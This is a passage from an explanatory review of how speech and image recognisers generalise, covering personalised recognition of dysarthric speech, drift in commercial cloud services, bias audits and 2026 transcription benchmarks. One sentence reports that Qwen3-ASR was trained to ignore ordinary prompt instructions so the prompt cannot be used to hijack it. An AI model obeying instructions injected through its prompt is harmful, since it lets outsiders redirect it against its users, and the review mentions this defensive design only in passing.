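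Another approach is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and add helpful information to the prompt, such as names that are likely to come up or a few transcribed examples. This is closest to what a person does in the first minute with a new accent, but recognisers don't always use the information well. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a model that received clinical information about the speaker with each recording. After fine-tuning with such information, the model correctly recognised 17% of the words with consonant errors that an audio-only version had missed, and 20% of those with vowel errors. These figures count only corrected errors, and the paper warns that a model may also invent corrections. The developers of Qwen3-ASR trained it to use lists of expected words but ignore ordinary instructions,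 so that nobody can hijack it through the prompt.

### Severely disordered speech

Disordered speech is a good test of adaptation because it is unfamiliar to most people and machines. Google's Project Euphonia fine-tuned recognisers for individual speakers. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) reports that by 2021 these models could sometimes beat human listeners on short phrases.

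Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, extended the comparison to whole sentences and spontaneous speech from one speaker with severe dysarthria. Listeners averaged a word error rate above 70%, as did three standard systems, Whisper large-v3, Google's Chirp 3 and Omnilingual. Fine-tuning models on the speaker's recordings made them clearly more accurate than the listeners, though their word error rates were still above 23%.

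An informal test in Rotterdam gave a similar result. *Computer outperforms humans in speech recognition*, an article in Delft's university magazine Delta, reports that festival visitors got 35.5% of a dysarthric man's words right, while a model Zhang had built from more than eight hours of recordings of the man got 86.4%. But the visitors had probably never heard him before.

The Czech study of a teenager with severe dysarthria and a tube in the windpipe is more informative, because it included four assistants who knew the speaker's voice. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* gives a character error rate of 56.5% for the personalised recogniser and an average of 71% for the assistants. The recogniser did significantly better than three of the assistants, but the fourth beat it. That assistant had helped to assemble the recordings and was used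 to hearing the voice alone, whereas the others normally also watch the speaker's lips and can ask the speaker to repeat things.

Nobody in that experiment had exactly the same training as the recogniser. A fairer test would give listeners hours of recordings with transcripts, then ask them to transcribe new recordings. Davis's listeners improved so much over 30 sentences that this training might well remove some of the machines' lead on these voices. It might not remove all of it, since three people who worked with the Czech speaker still did worse than the machine on sound alone.

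The recogniser also needed much preparation. Whisper large-v3 hadn't got a single word right, so the researchers started with a small version of Whisper and trained it on ordinary Czech. They then altered ordinary recordings to resemble the speaker's voice by replacing the voiced part of the sound with noise, slowing it fourfold and inserting random silences. Finally, they used about 27 hours of the speaker's own recordings.

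*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a public speech recogniser and averaging several of the resulting models roughly halved errors for 41 speakers. In a separate analysis of a single model, fine-tuning removed the largest share of errors for the speakers who were hardest to understand.

### Accuracy now and accuracy with little data

People can learn from less data while machines end up more accurate, so the two findings don't conflict. The number of training hours matters little to someone choosing a recogniser for a voice it has already trained on. It matters for claims about generalisation because more hours make it more likely that the machine has trained on something close to the test. Whisper large-v3's lead over British listeners in steady noise is an advantage for users, but it is weaker evidence of generalisation after 5 million hours of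 training than it would be after 10,000.

Learning efficiently matters most where data are scarce, as with small languages, new recording conditions or a single unusual voice. The Czech researchers held 137 recording sessions with one speaker at about three a week, or most of a year, whereas a recogniser that adapted as fast as Davis's listeners would have needed one session. The speaker found reading sentences aloud "a drag", so the researchers wrote dialogues about the speaker's interests to make the sessions bearable.

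## How commercial cloud services handle unfamiliar images and speech

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud recognition services, which run models on the provider's computers and let customers use them over the internet. A customer's program sends a photograph or a recording and gets back labels or a transcript, often with a confidence score, for a small fee per request.

Outsiders face two problems in testing how well a service generalises. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so nobody else can tell whether a picture is new to the model. Companies can also replace a model without telling anyone, so a test repeated a month later may be run on a different model. Researchers can avoid this second problem by using a model they can download, such as Whisper, and keeping the same copy for later tests.

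### How much the services change

In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) measured how the performance of commercial services changed over time by sending them the same test collections several times between 2020 and 2022. They stored 1,761,417 answers, on tasks that included recognising spoken commands and naming the objects in photographs. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and test collection. Since the test items stayed the same, the changes must have come from the services.

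One collection has 2,000 recordings of single digits spoken in American, French and German accents. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Service | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 30.1 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
| IBM | 74.7 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| Microsoft | 82.7 | 81.1 | 78.3 |

Google's service improved a great deal in a year, while Microsoft's got slightly worse each time it was tested. On another set of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 91.2%, then recovered to 98.5% a year later. Prices hardly changed, so customers could not tell from their bills that the services had.

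The change in a service's accuracy understates how many of its answers change. IBM's accuracy on the accented digits rose by 3.3 points between 2020 and 2021, but 20.6% of its answers were different. The update could therefore have corrected up to 12 answers in every 100 and made up to 9 correct ones wrong. Confidence can also rise while accuracy falls. Over the same year, Microsoft's accuracy fell slightly, but its average confidence in the answers that stayed the same rose by about 32 points. A customer whose staff check every low-confidence answer would have checked fewer answers even though more of them were wrong.

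Image services changed too. Everypixel's accuracy on a large collection of everyday photographs fell by more than 20 percentage points between 2020 and 2022, which put it behind Google's service. Services that recognise facial emotions barely changed, so a customer can't assume either that a service has changed or that it has stayed the same. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) leaves out one of the speech collections because that collection contains duplicate items with conflicting answers from the same service in the same period.

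Some services give different answers to identical requests. For *MU-BENCH*, Li and Ray (2026) sent thousands of phone recordings to commercial speech services twice in a row. OpenAI's service returned a different transcript 45% of the time and ElevenLabs' 20%, while Google's, Microsoft's and Deepgram's almost never did. Most of the differences were harmless, and the share of seriously wrong transcripts changed by at most 0.4 percentage points between runs. How the audio was sent made a bigger difference. Google's service got 11.9% of utterances seriously wrong when it received complete recordings and 16.3% when it received the audio live.

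### Image services from 2017 to 2021

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested how much random noise it took to change every label that Google's service gave a picture. They used a version of salt-and-pepper noise that sets a chosen share of the picture's colour values to their minimum or maximum.

The researchers started with 5% noise and added five points at a time until none of the original labels was left. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, this took 14.25% noise on average and never more than 35%. If noise changes each of a pixel's three colour values independently, a level of 14.25% alters at least one value in about 37% of the pixels. The service labelled a teapot with 10% noise "biology" and an aeroplane with 20% noise "bird".

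Hosseini and colleagues say that the objects in the noisy pictures are easy to recognise, which is plausible, but they didn't test this on anyone. They did show that the pictures still contained enough information for the service to label them, because smoothing them with a simple noise filter first restored most of the original labels. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that the service had become better at handling altered pictures by then, but that rotating a picture could still change its labels.

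*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) examines a natural shift in images, from rich homes to poor ones. The researchers used photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries, along with each family's monthly income. In February 2019 they sent pictures of 117 kinds of item to services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and also tested one model trained on public data. They counted an answer as correct if any of a system's first five labels matched the item.

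Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems labelled a picture of soap from a home in Nepal as food, and their guesses included cheese, burgers and turmeric.

The same pattern in all six systems suggests a shared cause, and the obvious candidate is their training data. ImageNet and two other public collections contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Their creators also found images mostly by searching in English, and searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns quite different pictures. Nobody outside the companies can check whether their private collections have the same gaps, but the model trained on public data also did worse on photographs from poorer homes.

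Part of the difference comes from how the collection labels objects. It labels some by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps food cool. A system that answers "pot" has recognised the object but is marked wrong. DeVries and colleagues also didn't test people, and those unfamiliar with the Nepalese soap might mistake it for cheese too.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three companies' services that label a face as male or female. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Default camera settings suit lighter skin and may have contributed to the gap, but awkward poses can't explain it because the portraits are formal and much alike.

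Ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem, because darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the people in two existing face collections that the researchers examined. An error rate of 34.7% on such a small group adds between 1.5 and 2.6 percentage points to the overall error rate.

The publicity had an effect. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises a 2019 re-audit by Raji and Buolamwini, which found that the companies had updated their services and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. But the improvement may have been limited to what the auditors had measured. According to *Saving Face* (2020), Microsoft's service labelled gender correctly for 99.94% of a set of celebrity photographs, with a difference of only 0.13 points between groups. Its accuracy on age was 74.09% and differed by up to 18 points between groups. Clarifai,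 whose gender labels had not been through a public audit, had notably larger gaps in gender accuracy than Microsoft and Amazon. These results are consistent with companies fixing only what auditors publish, but they don't prove it, because estimating age is harder for any system.

The gaps could also reappear when photographs were altered. *Two-Face* (2021), an audit of commercial face services, found the largest gaps for Amazon and Face++ on faces made to look like newsprint.

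All of these image audits are at least five years old, and the changes between 2020 and 2022 show how quickly such results can go out of date. Developers can now also send pictures to general vision-language models. In 2026, one of these models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, beat people on questions about pictures, while another, Claude Sonnet 5, got more than half of the altered pictures in CounterCount wrong. Neither finding shows whether there are still differences in results between rich and poor homes, or between darker and lighter faces.

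### Black and white speakers in 2020

The best-known audit of commercial speech recognition is by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, who tested five companies' services in 2020. They used 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five US cities, matching the two sets of recordings for age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

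The averages understate how often a transcript was useless. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that services got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. Each sample was about 15 seconds long.

The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to the part of each system that interprets the sounds, rather than to differences in grammar or vocabulary between African American English, which some of the speakers used, and other varieties. Koenecke suspects that the companies trained their systems mainly on white Americans' speech. This is the natural explanation, but only the companies can confirm it.

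### Specialist subjects, accents and languages in 2026

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial services and open models on 690 hours of speech, mostly from YouTube. The researchers preferred recent videos, to reduce the chance that a system had trained on them. The English recordings include about ten hours on each of twelve subjects. For these, the researchers calculated the word error rate (WER) on all words and on specialist terms and names alone. A language model had marked these terms and names in the correct transcripts. The table gives both rates for Microsoft's Azure and Google's Chirp 3, in percent.

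| Subject | Azure, all words | Chirp 3, all words | Azure, specialist terms | Chirp 3, specialist terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Agriculture | 7.0 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| Medicine | 6.1 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 13.1 |
| Law | 10.8 | 10.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| Military | 6.5 | 6.2 | 19.8 | 19.1 |
| AI technology | 10.6 | 10.5 | 28.6 | 27.6 |

Both services had a lower overall error rate in medicine than in any of the other eleven subjects, yet each got roughly one medical term in seven wrong. Specialist terms are rare in ordinary speech, and presumably in the training data, but they are the words a doctor or lawyer most needs transcribed correctly.

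The two services did about equally well on every subject in English but very differently on some groups of speakers. Azure's word error rate on Indian English was 33.0%, compared with 8.1% for Chirp 3. On Cantonese, Azure got 11.8% of characters wrong and Chirp 3 47.7%. Word error rates for Scottish speakers were high on both services, at 28.2% and 31.3%. A buyer who compared the services only on American lectures would miss these differences.

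Scores on standard tests did little to predict them either. Chirp 3's WER in Indonesian was 3.4% on FLEURS, a widely used collection of read sentences, but 20.0% on the YouTube recordings. In Malay, it was 3.9% on FLEURS and 29.0% on YouTube. In Japanese, Chirp 3 did better than Azure on FLEURS but worse on YouTube. The YouTube speech would be harder for people too, because it includes noise and overlapping voices. Tu and colleagues also removed segments that annotators couldn't make out, which would inflate any human score on the rest.

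Li and Ray tested six services on speech closer to everyday commercial use. Native speakers of five languages phoned an AI banking agent and played a customer, giving names, email addresses and confirmation codes, which produced 4,270 utterances. A language model then judged whether each transcript changed the meaning or got any part of such a detail wrong, and its judgments agreed well with those of human raters (κ = 0.78). The table gives the percentage of utterances with such a serious error, for complete recordings.

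| Service | English | Spanish | Turkish | Vietnamese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chirp 3 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 32.9 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2.8 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 22.1 | 31.2 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| xAI Grok | 5.8 | 20.2 | 27.3 | 34.3 | 42.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Mini Transcribe | 4.0 | 17.7 | 22.8 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 20.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

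The services were within three points of one another in English, but in Vietnamese the worst made more than seven times as many serious errors as the best. The Mandarin results look especially bad partly because about half of the Mandarin utterances gave a name, number or code, compared with 29% of the English ones. On the remaining utterances, the services did better in Mandarin than in Vietnamese.

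Utterances that gave details such as phone numbers had a lower average word error rate than other utterances (15.0% against 18.7%) but a much higher rate of serious errors (28.6% against 17.0%). A single wrong digit adds little to the word error rate but makes a phone number useless.

In *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in workplace dictation. They invented 1,482 web addresses, file paths, amounts and similar items and had people read them aloud in 300 recordings, so no system could have learned these items beforehand. Even the best of 19 setups got at least one item wrong in 31.3% of the recordings. The setup with the lowest word error rate ranked twelfth at getting the items right.

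### Failures outside the recogniser

In a commercial speech service, software separate from the recognition model usually detects when someone is speaking, splits the audio into segments and labels who said what. If any of this software fails, the transcript is wrong even if the model could have recognised the words.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* reports tests from October and November 2026 of eleven dictation systems, nine of them run by commercial providers. In a quiet room, Zoom's service and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same word error rate, 7.4% and 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's only to 8.8%. Zoom's service and two models from AssemblyAI left out 26% to 28% of the whispered words, while seven other systems left out at most 3%.

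Those figures come from 16 messages whispered by one person. In a second test, 107 people whispered a well-known passage. Zoom's service left out 23% of the words and the AssemblyAI models 7% each, while six other systems left out less than 2%. The same services had the problem in both tests, but its size depended on the speaker and the recording.

The eleventh system, Qwen3-ASR, left out 32% of the words in the first test. Because the researchers ran this model themselves, they could trace the problem to their own setup. A separate program that identifies which parts of the audio contain speech, called a voice activity detector, was treating much of the whispering as silence. With a more lenient detector setting, the share of omitted words fell to 6%.

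Whisper's WER was 10.1% when it received all the whispered audio. The WER rose to 51.4% when a popular detector called Silero first removed what it classed as silence, but was only 10.7% with a different detector, TEN. Whispering lacks the vocal cord vibration that marks normal speech, and Silero classed only 37% of the short slices of whispered audio as speech, compared with 79% for TEN. The recogniser was the same each time, so the extra errors don't measure how well Whisper itself generalises.

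Developers have a good reason to use speech detectors. OpenAI's hosted Whisper-1 returned text for all ten recordings that contained no speech, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." Cutting the audio at pauses and sending only the pieces with speech eliminated the invented text, but raised the word error rate (WER) on whispered messages from 7.7% to 23.4%.

The cause of missing words is harder to find in cloud services. Turning off AssemblyAI's detection of when a speaker has finished made little difference, and relaxing the equivalent setting in Zoom's service reduced the share of missing words only from 28% to 21%. The remaining omissions could come from the model or from another hidden part of the service. Other failures were unrelated to recognition, such as when Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of 100 clips with several people talking in the background. The researchers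 had to score those clips as empty transcripts.

The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, so they have a conflict of interest in evaluating its competitors. They released their English recordings and every transcript, which lets others check the results.

In conversations, a transcription service must also work out who is speaking. *Decoding disparities* examines recordings of nurses visiting patients at home. Amazon's general transcription service had a word error rate (WER) of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. Much of this error came from assigning words to the wrong speaker, even when the service had recognised them correctly. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that, in the same recordings, Amazon's median WER was 50% for Black patients and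 33% for white patients. Some of that gap may also come from speaker mix-ups rather than recognition errors.

### What the errors mean for patients and users

*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical studies, reports that services from Google and Amazon got sounds such as "mm-hm" wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by omitting or distorting them. These errors matter in medicine because "mm-hm" may be a patient's entire reply to a question about chest pain. Systems almost never transcribed the name of the heart drug metoprolol succinate correctly, and in radiology they often confused "left" and "right". Commercial systems also sometimes added filler words that nobody had said.

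Researchers found these errors in tests, which don't show that a patient was harmed. A doctor who reads the transcript soon after the visit will probably notice a garbled drug name. Fluent invented text is more dangerous because it doesn't look like a mistake. The automatic judge used by Atwany and colleagues flagged hallucinations in Whisper's transcripts of medical consultations and court hearings. Someone reading a transcript without the recording has no way to find them.

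Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied how African American users experience recognition errors and found that the errors affected them negatively and made them feel like outsiders. An average word error rate (WER) doesn't capture this harm, because an error that annoys someone once counts the same as one that happens to the same person every day.

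### When the lack of a human score matters

Koenecke's study, the image audits of 2017 to 2019 and the speech tests of 2026 show that services do much better on some inputs than on others, so a hospital or a bank has good reason to test a service on its own patients or customers. These studies don't show that people generalise better, because they did not score people on the same items.

A human score matters less when the services disagree. If seven dictation systems transcribe nearly all of the whispered words, the words are audible, and a system that omits a quarter of them has failed regardless of how a person would have scored. Azure likewise failed on Indian English, where its error rate was four times that of Chirp 3 on the same recordings.

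When every service fails on a set of recordings, a human comparison is needed to tell whether the task was possible. In the dictation study, all eleven systems had error rates of about 49% to 62% on Arabic from the United Arab Emirates with their default settings. The recordings might be hard for anyone, or the systems may have trained on too little speech of this kind. Some correct transcripts may also have been counted as wrong, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling. Having native listeners transcribe the same 20 clips could narrow down the explanations in an afternoon.

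The few direct comparisons between commercial speech services and people, such as those on Dutch children's speech and emergency radio, give mixed results.
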